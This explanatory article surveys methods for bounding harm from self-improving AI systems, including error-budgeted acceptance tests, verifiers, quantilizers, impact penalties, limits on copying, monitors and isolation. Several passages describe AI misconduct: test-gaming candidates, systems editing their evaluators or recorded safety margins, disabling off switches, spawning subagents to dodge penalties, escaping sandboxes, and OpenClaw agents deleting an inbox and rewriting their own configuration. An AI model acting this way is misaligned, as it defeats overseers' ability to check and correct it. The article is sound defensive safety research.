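About 2,400 tasks are enough to give the first test a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement, and about 5,900 are enough for the 500th. Detecting a one-point improvement takes a hundred times as many tasks in both cases. The shrinking budget thus adds far fewer tasks than shrinking improvements do.

### Does the budget help in practice?

In the paper's first experiment, a program estimated the areas under 36 curves and could change how finely it divided each one. Wu and colleagues ran each acceptance rule 2,000 times for 40 rounds. They knew the true effect of every change, so they could count the mistakes.

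| Acceptance rule | Runs with a bad acceptance | Problems solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Fresh test, 5% error rate each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Fresh tests sharing a 5% budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The shared budget prevented the mistakes that screening made, but it used about 8.9 times as many comparisons. Fresh tests without a shared budget did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons, so the benefit came from the fresh evidence. When the researchers required more accurate answers, screening accepted no bad changes, and the budgeted rule achieved the same result with about three times as many comparisons.

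The budget made more of a difference in a simulation with noisier results, cutting the share of runs with a bad acceptance from between 3% and 4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and it also blocked many useful changes. When even the best available improvements were small, the budgeted rule accepted about 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 for separate tests at 5%.

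Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on a neural network that sorts images into 100 categories. In the first confirmation test, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 of 25,000 draws and the current version alone on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. The next candidate had scored 0.43 points higher during development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, and the system rejected it. These two attempts show that the procedure can run on a real learning system, but not how often it would make mistakes over hundreds of changes.

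The revised paper no longer counts some earlier results as certified. These include apparent gains on CIFAR-10, an image-recognition benchmark, and LunarLander, a simulated landing task. The average gains were positive, but the statistical lower bounds in the paper's graphs were below zero.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a summed error budget to agents that edit their own prompts, code and tools. Their method accepts a change if its gains on tasks the agent used to fail outweigh its possible losses elsewhere. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a change adds five points to its overall score through those tasks. If performance on the other 80% shifts by at most five points on average, the overall score loses at most four points there, so it still rises by at least one.

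In their experiment, only two of 288 proposed changes to a data-science agent passed validation. Repeated runs on separate tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the changes had met the target for improvement, depending on how the agent generated them, though these estimates are very uncertain. One rejected change appeared to add 14.6 points, but the 48 validation tasks could only establish a gain of at least 3.8, below the target of five. The repeated runs supported a gain of at least 5.5 points. Cai and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of test runs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the agent's current score and a perfect one.

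### Improvement is not safety

A certificate from a Statistical Gödel Machine applies to the average of a stated score. Wu and colleagues state that it does not limit catastrophic losses. For example, the AFlow workflow that got better at programming while refusing fewer harmful requests could have received a valid certificate for its programming score.

Developers could certify a safety score instead, but requiring every update to improve safety would block updates that leave it unchanged. A looser rule might accept any update that makes the agent at most one point less safe. Fifty such updates could lower the score by 50 points even if every test result were correct. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Feng, Emerson and Simon on this problem in medical software, where it is called "bio-creep". Comparing each new version with the original, not only with its parent, prevents the gradual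 decline.

Rare disasters are harder to detect. If scores run from 0 to 1, an update that causes a disaster once in a million tasks lowers the average by at most a millionth. A tester would need about three million tasks without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The tester would also have to recognise a disaster when it happened.

### Finite risk and endless improvement

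The budgeted rule's missed improvements might come from an inefficient test. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that some of the loss is unavoidable. This single-author preprint sets two conditions for safe self-improvement. Write δₙ for the false acceptance rate at step n and tₙ for the probability of accepting a good change:

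- Finite total risk: δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- Unlimited improvement: t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite.

A test that rejects everything meets the first condition and fails the second. A test with constant error rates does the reverse.

If good and bad changes overlap in whatever the test measures, then the two probabilities obey

tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is between 0 and 1. Some bad changes get the same results as good ones, so a test that shuts out almost all the bad changes must also shut out almost all the good ones.

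Suppose test results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for bad changes and on 1 for good ones. The separation, which is the distance between the centres in standard deviations, is then 1, and the inequality holds with C = 2.72 and β = 2/3. If δₙ = 0.05/n², the total risk is about 0.08. The right-hand side, summed over every n, is about 1.3, so even if every proposal were good, the system would accept at most about 1.3 of them on average, however long it ran.

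The impossibility result covers false acceptance rates that shrink at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, including the δ/[k(k+1)] schedule. It doesn't cover rates proportional to 1/(n ln² n), which shrink more slowly but still have a finite total. An ideal test using those rates may meet both conditions.

Scrivens therefore also calculates a limit for a fixed number of steps. Take a million proposed changes and a total budget of 1:

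1. The best way to divide the budget is evenly, so each test gets a false acceptance rate of one in a million.
2. Only one bad change in a million scores above 4.75, so that is the passing score.
3. A good change must then score 3.75 standard deviations above its own average. The probability is about 0.000087.
4. If all million proposals are good, the test accepts about 87.

A sound verifier, which never accepts a bad change, could accept half of the good ones, or 500,000, without using any of the budget.

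| Good changes proposed | Accepted by the best test | Accepted by a sound verifier that passes half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

A budget of 1 is large. If all million changes were bad, the test would accept one on average, and the chance of accepting at least one would be 63%. Cutting the budget to 0.01 would reduce that chance to 1%, but the test would then accept only about two of a million good changes. A finite total risk guarantees only a nonzero, possibly small, chance of never accepting a bad change, although Scrivens describes it as making the system almost surely safe.

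### More evidence can raise the limit

The figure of 87 assumes that the separation stays at 1. If the overlap comes from noise in the test, testing each change on more tasks reduces the overlap. Using four times as many independent tasks halves the noise and doubles the separation. Raising the separation to 4.75 would take about 23 times as many tasks per change. The test could then accept half of the good changes at the same false acceptance rate, matching the verifier's 500,000.

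Longer runs with the same total budget would need more tasks per change, but that number would grow only roughly with the logarithm of the number of changes. Scrivens's result does not rule this out, because even the version for changing distributions assumes a fixed limit on how distinguishable good and bad changes become. In a related result, Wu and colleagues prove that a system with a finite error budget eventually stops accepting changes if the evidence in each test is limited. They note that their theorem may not apply if the evidence per test keeps growing.

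Running more tasks doesn't help if the test leaves out the situations in which a change does harm. Scrivens also reports separations of just 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical control systems. At 0.09, with a budget of 1, the best test would accept fewer than two in a million good changes.

The result also assumes that proposed changes vary continuously, as neural-network weights do. Agents that rewrite their code make discrete edits, so the theorem may not apply to them directly. The bell-curve calculation still applies to any test whose scores have those distributions.

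Selection is also likely to change the mix of proposals over time. The impossibility result can still apply, but only if the limit on distinguishability holds throughout and the error rates shrink fast enough.

### A verifier that accepts nearby changes

Scrivens's verifier accepts any change that leaves the system close enough to a version already known to be safe. Suppose a controller always keeps a robot at least two metres from every obstacle, and each unit of change in the controller's parameters shifts the robot's path by at most ten metres. Any change smaller than 0.2 units then shifts the path by less than two metres and cannot cause a collision. In general, the safe radius is m/L, where m is the safety margin and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that behaviour can change per unit of change in the parameters.

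This verifier also accepts or rejects each change, so the inequality would apply to it if good and bad changes overlapped everywhere. The inequality does not apply because there are no bad changes inside the radius. A statistical classifier that measured the distance from the safe version could avoid the inequality in the same way. A gate therefore avoids it by finding a region without bad changes, whether we call the gate a classifier or a verifier.

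The verifier can accept 500,000 changes without letting the system move far from the original, because every accepted version must stay within the same radius of it. Scrivens calculates that between 2.3 and 11.6 training steps fit within that radius for four language-model architectures, ranging from a toy model to one with about seven billion parameters. Before the system can go further, someone has to establish that a new version is safe and measure its margin.

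The preprint's largest experiment used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. The experiment did not test whether the model would help someone make a weapon. All 50 changes tested inside the radius were safe, and the estimated acceptance rate for good changes was 35%. Only eight of the 100 changes tested outside the radius were unsafe, so the verifier would have rejected 92 safe ones.

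Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant for GPT-2 from 100 random directions and multiplied it by five for safety. The guarantee could be false if the sample missed a steeper direction. The reported margin of 16.31 and constant of 0.168 give a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53 in the experiment. The 50 safe results therefore come from within the smaller radius and provide little support for the larger one. The largest system for which Scrivens has bounds that don't rely on estimated constants has 17,408 parameters. Scrivens reports tests on a larger language model in a companion paper.

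### Why learning needs a limit on capacity

Self-modification can also make evidence less informative by expanding the range of things that a system can learn. Suppose a program labels points on a line as positive or negative using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labels on ten different points, even labels from coin flips, so a perfect score on those ten is not by itself evidence about the next point. The VC dimension of a family of predictors, a standard measure of capacity, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For these polynomials it is 10.

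Now suppose the program raises the degree by one whenever this helps it fit its data. Each step looks like an improvement, but if the degree has no limit, no fixed number of examples can guarantee good predictions on new points. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this conflict the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper, originally titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, in 2026.

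Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that self-modification preserves a learning guarantee that holds for every data distribution if and only if the combined family of versions the system can reach has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because the combined family can still have unlimited capacity.

Under one proposal, a system accepts a change only if the change improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and the new version belongs to a family whose capacity the developer capped beforehand. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least a fixed amount τ. If the error rate starts at 30%, the lowest reachable rate is 10% and τ is two percentage points, the system can accept at most ten changes.

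This method deals with repetition without dividing an error budget among the tests. It limits the validation error for every predictor in the capped family at once, so the system can reuse the same validation data many times. Ignoring constants, the possible error for a family of capacity K with n validation examples is about

√[(K + ln(1/δ))/n].

With K = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, this is about one percentage point. With a capacity of a billion, the same precision would take about ten trillion examples. The guarantee is practical for small models but not, in this form, for large neural networks. Large networks often predict well without such a guarantee, so exceeding the cap doesn't mean learning will fail.

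The 2026 position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* applies the argument to human feedback. It argues that if an agent expands its own capacity without limit, a finite set of corrections may eventually stop generalising. For example, the agent could obey all 100 corrections people have given it and still behave arbitrarily in the next situation.

### When the system influences the test

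An error budget accounts for bad luck in the choice of test tasks, but not for a candidate that behaves well only during tests, as Ofria's digital organisms did. Such a candidate does score better on the test distribution, so its certificate is correct but is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Running more test tasks would only increase confidence in the misleading result.

Selection can also raise the scores of bad changes. In Scrivens's example, a test with a passing score of 4.75 accepts one bad change in a million. If bad changes came to score as well as good ones and the passing score stayed the same, the test would accept 87 in a million. Raising the passing score would restore the low false acceptance rate, but the test would then accept good changes as rarely as bad ones.

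No harmful change lies inside a correctly calculated radius, so the distance verifier will not accept one, however closely it resembles a safe change. But a system that can alter the recorded safety margin, the Lipschitz constant or the description of the safe version could make the verifier accept harmful changes.

The two-check rule has the same weakness. A system that can edit the rule might weaken it to allow changes that raise its score. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest fixing the rule permanently, enforcing it from outside the system or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the capacity limit. The last option needs another check to enforce it, and they say they have not fully solved this regress.

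*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that can edit its harness (the scaffolding around a language model), but all the safeguards are in parts it cannot modify. The safeguards include a check on which files the agent edits and a scan for attempts to get answers without doing the task. Protecting an evaluator prevents the agent from rewriting it, but the agent may still find the evaluator's blind spots.

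A system can influence later evidence without changing the evaluator. People may give an improved agent harder or riskier work, so the tasks used to certify it no longer represent its use. Cai and colleagues can correct their guarantee for this shift, but someone must set an upper bound on its effect before deployment. That bound is a prediction about people's behaviour, and the test does not provide it.

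Keeping an evaluator fixed for ever does not fully solve the problem either, because developers may discover that it rewards the wrong thing. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows edits to the system's local evaluator only when its results diverge from those of a real-world evaluator. It treats edits to the definition of correctness differently from edits that only guide the search. For a Statistical Gödel Machine, a new evaluator requires a new argument that the tests are valid, and old certificates do not justify adopting it. The error budget must also carry over from one evaluator to the next. If the system got a new 5% error budget each time the evaluator changed, ten independent periods could bring the chance of at least one bad acceptance to 40%.

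## How can harm be limited when behaviour cannot be predicted?

An error budget limits how often a test is wrong, but it can't help if nobody knows what to test for. Developers can still limit the process that produces the behaviour by selecting less aggressively, penalising side effects, restricting copying, keeping the search away from dangerous candidates, and restricting what the candidates can reach. These limits don't require a forecast of behaviour, but each relies on an assumption about something else, such as how often unselected candidates are harmful, and fails if that assumption is wrong.

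### Choosing at random from the best tenth

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will take a disastrous one whenever the score overrates it enough. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a less aggressive agent, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It works as follows:

1. Start from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.
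2. Rank the actions by expected score.
3. Keep the best actions that together make up a fraction q of the total probability.
4. Choose one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as before.

If q is 10%, each remaining action becomes ten times as likely as it was, and the others become impossible. Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a and c(a) for the harm it does, which must be zero or more. The quantilizer's expected harm is then at most

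Σ [γ(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a),

which is 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution.

Suppose a human trader's decisions cost other people $2 each on average. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of those decisions costs them at most $20 on average, and one that chooses from the top 1% costs them at most $200. Designers can use this bound on expected harm without listing the ways a trade could hurt someone. Taylor also showed that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way, so a designer who wants higher scores needs a better base distribution or a looser bound.

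Any agent that settles for less than the maximum might still build a second agent that maximises. If people in the base distribution would almost never do that, a quantilizer will rarely do it either, even if building one would score well.

The bound is weaker when an agent quantilizes repeatedly. Suppose a market crash requires one unusual trade on each of three successive days, and a human trader makes each trade with a probability of 1%, so the human causes a crash with a probability of one in a million. An agent that quantilizes at 10% every day can make each trade ten times as likely, which raises the probability of a crash to as much as one in a thousand. If it instead quantilized once over three-day plans, the probability would be at most one in 100,000, but it would have to commit to a plan without seeing how the first day went.

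How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. But a simple approximation is to draw ten actions from the base distribution and take the best. One round of an evolutionary algorithm does the same with its candidates.

### Selection over several generations

Suppose each candidate has probability p of having some harmful property. If a developer draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner can have the property only if at least one of the n has it, and the chance of that is at most np. Choosing the best of ten therefore makes any outcome at most ten times as likely as it would be with a single draw. This is true whatever the score measures, even if it rewards the harm.

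Now suppose the winner has n mutated offspring, the best of those is kept, and this repeats for G generations. In an unselected lineage, each program has one mutated offspring, which always replaces it. Compared with that lineage, selection makes any particular offspring at most n times as likely to come next at each step, so it makes any particular series of G offspring at most n^G times as likely. If an unselected lineage becomes harmful within G generations with probability p, a selected lineage does so with probability at most n^G × p.

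If p is one in a million and there are ten offspring per generation, the bound is one in a thousand after three generations. After six it reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. p may also rise as the run gets longer, because it has to cover a whole lineage of G generations.

The bound can be nearly exact. Suppose the harm requires three specific edits in order, each offspring has a 1% chance of getting the next one, and each edit raises the score. With ten offspring per generation, the chance that at least one gets the next edit is about 9.6%, so the chance that the selected lineage acquires all three in three generations is about 0.087%.

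Selecting less often helps more than producing fewer candidates. A developer could make the same 30 edits by letting ten lineages change for three generations without selection, then picking the best of the ten. The harm would then be at most ten times as likely as in a single unselected lineage, instead of up to a thousand times as likely with selection every generation. But a useful combination of three rare edits would be much harder to find, because the bound applies equally to good outcomes.

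The bound is useless for long runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment lasted 80 rounds, and even with two candidates per round the factor would be 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴.

The bound is also useful only if the baseline is safe. If a language model's edits remove a safety check 5% of the time, choosing the best of ten could raise that to 40%, and after two generations the n^G bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Imitating people gives a reasonable baseline for decisions that people already make safely, but there is no human record for many of the programs an open-ended search might try. A uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability, is easy to define but may include many dangerous options, so quantilizing is not a safeguard by itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula for quantilizers and considers this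 uniform case.

A changing variation operator is a more serious problem for self-improving systems. In experiments by Gurkan and colleagues, changing a few words of the prompt made a language model's edits far more varied. A hyperagent can make such changes to its own rewriting procedure. The inequality still holds if the unselected lineages can rewrite their procedures too, but the developer must then measure p on those lineages. A value of p measured with the original procedure may be wrong by any amount. The same applies if the language model sees the scores or failure logs of earlier candidates, since selection then affects both which edits it proposes and which survive.

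### Penalising side effects

Selecting less aggressively limits every unusual outcome, including useful ones. An impact measure is more specific, because it lowers an agent's score according to how much the agent changes its surroundings. The designer can use one without predicting what the agent will do, but has to define what counts as a large change.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, count the situations that an agent makes harder to reach. Let R(x, s) be between 0 and 1 and measure how easily the agent can get from situation x to situation s. If the agent is now in x and would have been in b had it done nothing, the penalty is the average over all situations s of

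max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0).

Suppose a robot can stand on either side of a room containing a vase that is either intact or broken, so there are four possible situations. If the robot does nothing, it can later reach all four. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two with a broken vase. Reachability therefore differs by 1 for two of the four situations, and the penalty is the average difference, 0.5. With a penalty weight of 10, breaking the vase loses the robot 5 points, so doing it for a shortcut worth one point is no longer worthwhile.

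When an agent is penalised for changing the world compared with doing nothing, the definition of "doing nothing" can affect its behaviour. In one of the paper's simulated grid worlds, the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. When the penalty used a comparison with a world where the agent had never acted, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. This reduced the penalty because the vase would have broken without the agent. When the penalty instead compared each action with doing nothing for that one step, the agent had no reason to put the vase back.

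Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The designer chooses several auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the score that the agent could eventually get on goal i if it took action a in situation s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty for an action is the sum of

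|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

over all the auxiliary goals. Gains count as well as losses. Suppose that an agent could score 8 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another, but could score 10 and 9 after disabling its off switch, because nobody could then interrupt it. Disabling the switch has a penalty of 2 + 3 = 5. Relative reachability would not penalise this increase in power unless it also made some situation harder to reach.

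*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a set of large grid worlds in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. The agent has to create or remove certain patterns and can easily destroy others while doing so. With just one randomly generated auxiliary goal, agents completed their tasks and avoided many of the side effects. The goal didn't have to resemble anything the designers cared about, which is encouraging, but SafeLife has no people and no agents that build other agents.

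Both methods have several weaknesses:

- Doing nothing can be the dangerous option. If an agent is steering a car, comparing its actions with letting go of the wheel gives a poor baseline.
- Without extra weights, relative reachability treats all situations as equally important. Killing a person might make no more of them unreachable than breaking a vase.
- The agent may build a helper. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2020 that an agent could create a subagent that has a large effect on the world, while arranging for its own measured abilities to stay the same.
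- Small penalties can hide a large total. A million agents that each make a barely noticeable change may together transform a market.

The helper problem matters most here, since a self-improving system is supposed to build successors. Attainable utility preservation also discourages self-improvement directly, because an agent that becomes more capable can usually achieve more on almost any auxiliary goal. Lowering the penalty's weight permits improvement but also permits other ways of gaining power. To allow only the improvement, a designer would have to specify which gains in ability are acceptable.

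### Keeping the number of copies small

Someone who can't limit what a program does may still be able to limit how many copies of it exist. The standard model is a branching process, in which each member of a population leaves a random number of successors, drawn independently from the same distribution.

If the average is 0.8 successors, one founder has 0.8 successors on average in the next generation, 0.64 in the one after that, and so on. The expected total over all generations, including the founder, is

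1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

The lineage is certain to die out, and by Markov's inequality the chance that it ever has 100 or more members is at most 5%. Both results depend only on how often the programs reproduce. If each member can do at most $10 of harm over its lifetime, the expected harm from one founder is at most $50.

The limit applies separately to each founder. If people release ten new founders every generation, the population levels off at about 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. If they double the number of founders every generation, the population eventually doubles each generation too, even though every lineage still dies out. A rule that restricts how often an AI system copies itself therefore doesn't limit the total number of systems if companies keep increasing the number they launch.

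A fitter variant can break the limit even when the supply of founders is fixed. Suppose one successor in a thousand is a variant that leaves 1.2 successors on average. A thousand founders have about 4,000 successors in total, so we should expect about four of these variants. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of rare, independent events), each variant has a 31% chance of starting a lineage that never dies out, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%. The expected size of a variant's lineage grows by 20% per generation, reaching about 9,100 living members after 50 generations.

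Measuring an average reproduction rate of 0.8 before release is therefore not enough, because a variant that reproduces faster may appear later. Someone has to keep measuring reproduction and remove fast-growing lineages while they are small, which is much easier on a company's own servers than after a release. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that models that are stolen, or that copy themselves out of a company's control, could improve themselves or other systems in dangerous ways.

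Past releases of organisms give some reason for caution. Ecoffet and colleagues describe how an attempt to increase honey production created "killer bees", and how cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were brought in for. These cases show that people can badly misjudge how an organism will reproduce in a new environment, even when they have watched it reproduce elsewhere, though they don't show that released software would spread in the same way.

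A physical limit is more reliable than an average. If each copy needs its own processor and only a thousand processors are available, at most a thousand copies can run at once, however fit they are. This limit holds as long as the copies can't rent or steal more processors, or learn to share one.

### Searching without trying dangerous candidates

Filtering the results of a search cannot prevent harm caused by testing a bad candidate. A robot controller may wreck the robot during its first test, and a recipe for a dangerous virus may leak as soon as a system writes it down. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem "selective discovery". They ask how a search can find desirable designs without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, and how much effort this takes for a given level of confidence.

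They suggest two benchmarks. In the simpler one, novelty search has to discover as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. The other uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible results into niches and keeps the best candidate found for each. The designer lists wanted and forbidden niches, and the algorithm has to reach high scores in the wanted ones without ever discovering a high-scoring candidate for a forbidden one.

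Suppose the niches are kinds of object in evolved pictures, with cups and bowls wanted and guns forbidden. An algorithm might use the labels' meanings to breed from pictures of plates and avoid pictures of pipes. But the value of an open-ended search comes partly from unexpected stepping stones, and a pipe might have been the best route to a cup with a handle. The benchmark would measure how much the search loses by avoiding such routes.

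One solution is to expand outwards from behaviour that people already know to be safe. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a distance ε of known safe behaviours, and point to methods from reinforcement learning that use the confidence bounds of a statistical model to reject risky trials. As with Scrivens's verifier, the safety margin determines how far the search can safely move, but here each trial provides a new margin:

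1. A delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second stops within 0.5 metres. The designer requires it to stop within 2 metres.
2. Suppose engineers know that each extra metre per second adds at most 1 metre to the stopping distance. The search can then safely test speeds up to 2.5 metres per second.
3. At 2.5, the robot stops within 1.2 metres. That leaves 0.8 metres to spare, so the search can safely test speeds up to 3.3.

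The search can go far by repeating these steps, but it can't cross a dangerous region to reach a safe one on the other side. For programs, it is hard to find a measure of distance that makes the second step true. Changing one character in a command can make it delete a different folder, so two programs with nearly the same text may behave very differently. Sheth and colleagues suggest using language models to assess novelty and risk where nobody can specify them formally. The limit then depends on how accurate those assessments are, and the search may find candidates that the models assess wrongly.

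### Human selection and what it costs

People can also steer the search. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest letting them choose the parents, change the incentives during a run, stop a dangerous agent or continue breeding the finished products. Breeders have made foxes tame in 30 generations, which suggests that selection can produce gentle behaviour without a formal definition of it. In an earlier experiment, adding human choices to novelty search made it more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing whether human input can also make the products safer.

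The main obstacle to having people review every candidate program is the time it would take. FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to evolve programs, took about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing items into bins, according to Sheth and colleagues. If a person spent ten seconds on each candidate, reviewing a million would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Ten seconds is also very little time to notice a hidden flaw in a program.

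Ecoffet and colleagues propose training a model of people's preferences to make most of the choices. Sheth and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which a monitor that uses few resources screens every candidate and passes suspicious ones to a reviewer that uses more. If the monitor flags 1% of a million candidates, a person spending ten seconds on each flagged candidate would need about 28 hours. But no person sees the dangerous candidates that the monitor fails to flag. If the search produces 200 dangerous candidates and the monitor misses 5% of them, ten get through.

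Sheth and colleagues also propose several ways to slow or redirect the search:

- A complexity budget limits how much an artifact can differ from the one before it, so that people have time to understand each change.
- General rules forbid some actions whatever the system invents, though they can't cover every kind of harm.
- Adaptive alignment keeps updating the feedback on what people want as the system enters new situations.
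- Overseers that are themselves open-ended could evolve alongside the main system and learn to recognise new kinds of danger.
- Continuous testing could use harder tasks as the system improves, with attackers probing the whole process as well as single agents.

These proposals are presented as research directions, not complete solutions. A complexity budget seems the easiest to enforce, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. The open-ended overseer has the most obvious problem, because a developer who can't predict the main system would then depend on a second one that is also hard to predict.

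According to Sheth and colleagues, speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. This is plausible for a system that already balances the three as well as possible, but it isn't a theorem, and a badly designed system could improve in all three. For example, a developer who fixes a slow monitor that misses obvious attacks may gain speed and safety without losing any novelty.

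### Restricting what a system can reach

The simplest hard bounds come from limiting an agent's permissions. Suppose an agent can spend at most $50 and send at most 20 emails a day, and runs for 30 days. However it evolves, it can spend no more than $1,500 and send no more than 600 emails in total. The spending limit caps the money lost through the agent's spending, but the email limit doesn't cap the harm its emails can do, because one email can contain a stolen password or a threat.

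A permission has to be kept where the agent can't change or lose it. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that had been instructed to ask before acting on its user's email. When the agent's memory filled up, the software that compressed it dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. The user couldn't stop it remotely. If the agent's account had allowed it to read emails but not delete them, it couldn't have deleted the inbox even after losing the instruction.

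An OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Making the file read-only would have blocked those edits. Developers also have to restrict which tools an agent can install. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in ClawHub, a registry of more than 5,400 skills for OpenClaw agents.

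Isolation means running the whole search in an environment without access to the outside world. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers used a version of it. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports that in 2026 agents under test reached real outside systems, so a developer who relies on isolation needs separate evidence that it works.

That evidence is hard to get because a long search makes many attempts. If each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of a million independent candidates succeeds is about 63%. If getting out raises a candidate's score, for instance by giving it access to the answers, selection will favour candidates that come close. Developers can reduce this risk by adding a second barrier. If each barrier fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But if one stolen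 administrator password opens both, the second barrier gives no protection against that attack.

Capping computing power limits how many candidates a search can try, and so how many chances there are to get past the barriers, but it doesn't limit the harm that one candidate can do once it escapes.

Isolation also can't last if people want to use the products. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term failures to occur when an agent moves from a simulator to the real world. They suggest rehearsing the move by evolving agents in a crude simulator and then testing them in a more accurate one. For POET, the system that evolves obstacle courses, researchers could simply change some of the physical constants. An agent that fails this test is probably not ready for release, but passing is weaker evidence that an agent is ready, because the real world may differ from both simulators in the same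 way.

### When should the limits become stricter?

A company won't want to isolate every system that helps to improve another one, so it needs a threshold for deciding which ones to isolate. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology announced a project to develop such thresholds, with an initial grant of $875,000 (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The institute noted that there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

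Some companies have their own thresholds. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes one that OpenAI calls Critical. A system crosses it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The post objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement or say how many months count as several. Waiting three months for confirmation would also allow about three more generations, at four weeks per generation.

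The post proposes that developers stop when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, already measures this kind of time horizon. The proposal is more precise than OpenAI's threshold, but testing directly whether a model has reached the limit requires tasks that each take people about two months.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than self-improvement. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public report, and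 that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If more computing power explains the faster progress, a threshold based on speed alone would be a poor test of self-improvement.

*Iron Makes Iron* argues that people have long used AI to improve AI, and that the real danger is letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight. On this view, the threshold for concern should depend on who makes the decisions as well as how fast the models improve. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Krystal Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model is riskier if it can change its own evaluator, start training runs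 or approve its successor. A developer can check those permissions without predicting what the model will do with them.

Anthropic has adopted a limit that doesn't depend on crossing a threshold. According to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, the company said around the start of December that it would wait two weeks before using any new advanced model to create successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier proposed 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait. A two-week wait allows at most 26 generations a year, compared with about four for a 90-day wait, but neither limits how much a model can change in one generation. A wait also gives people time to find problems before a model influences its successor. Two weeks may be too short for problems that appear gradually, since it took people that long to notice that the OpenClaw agent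 had been adding to its own instructions.
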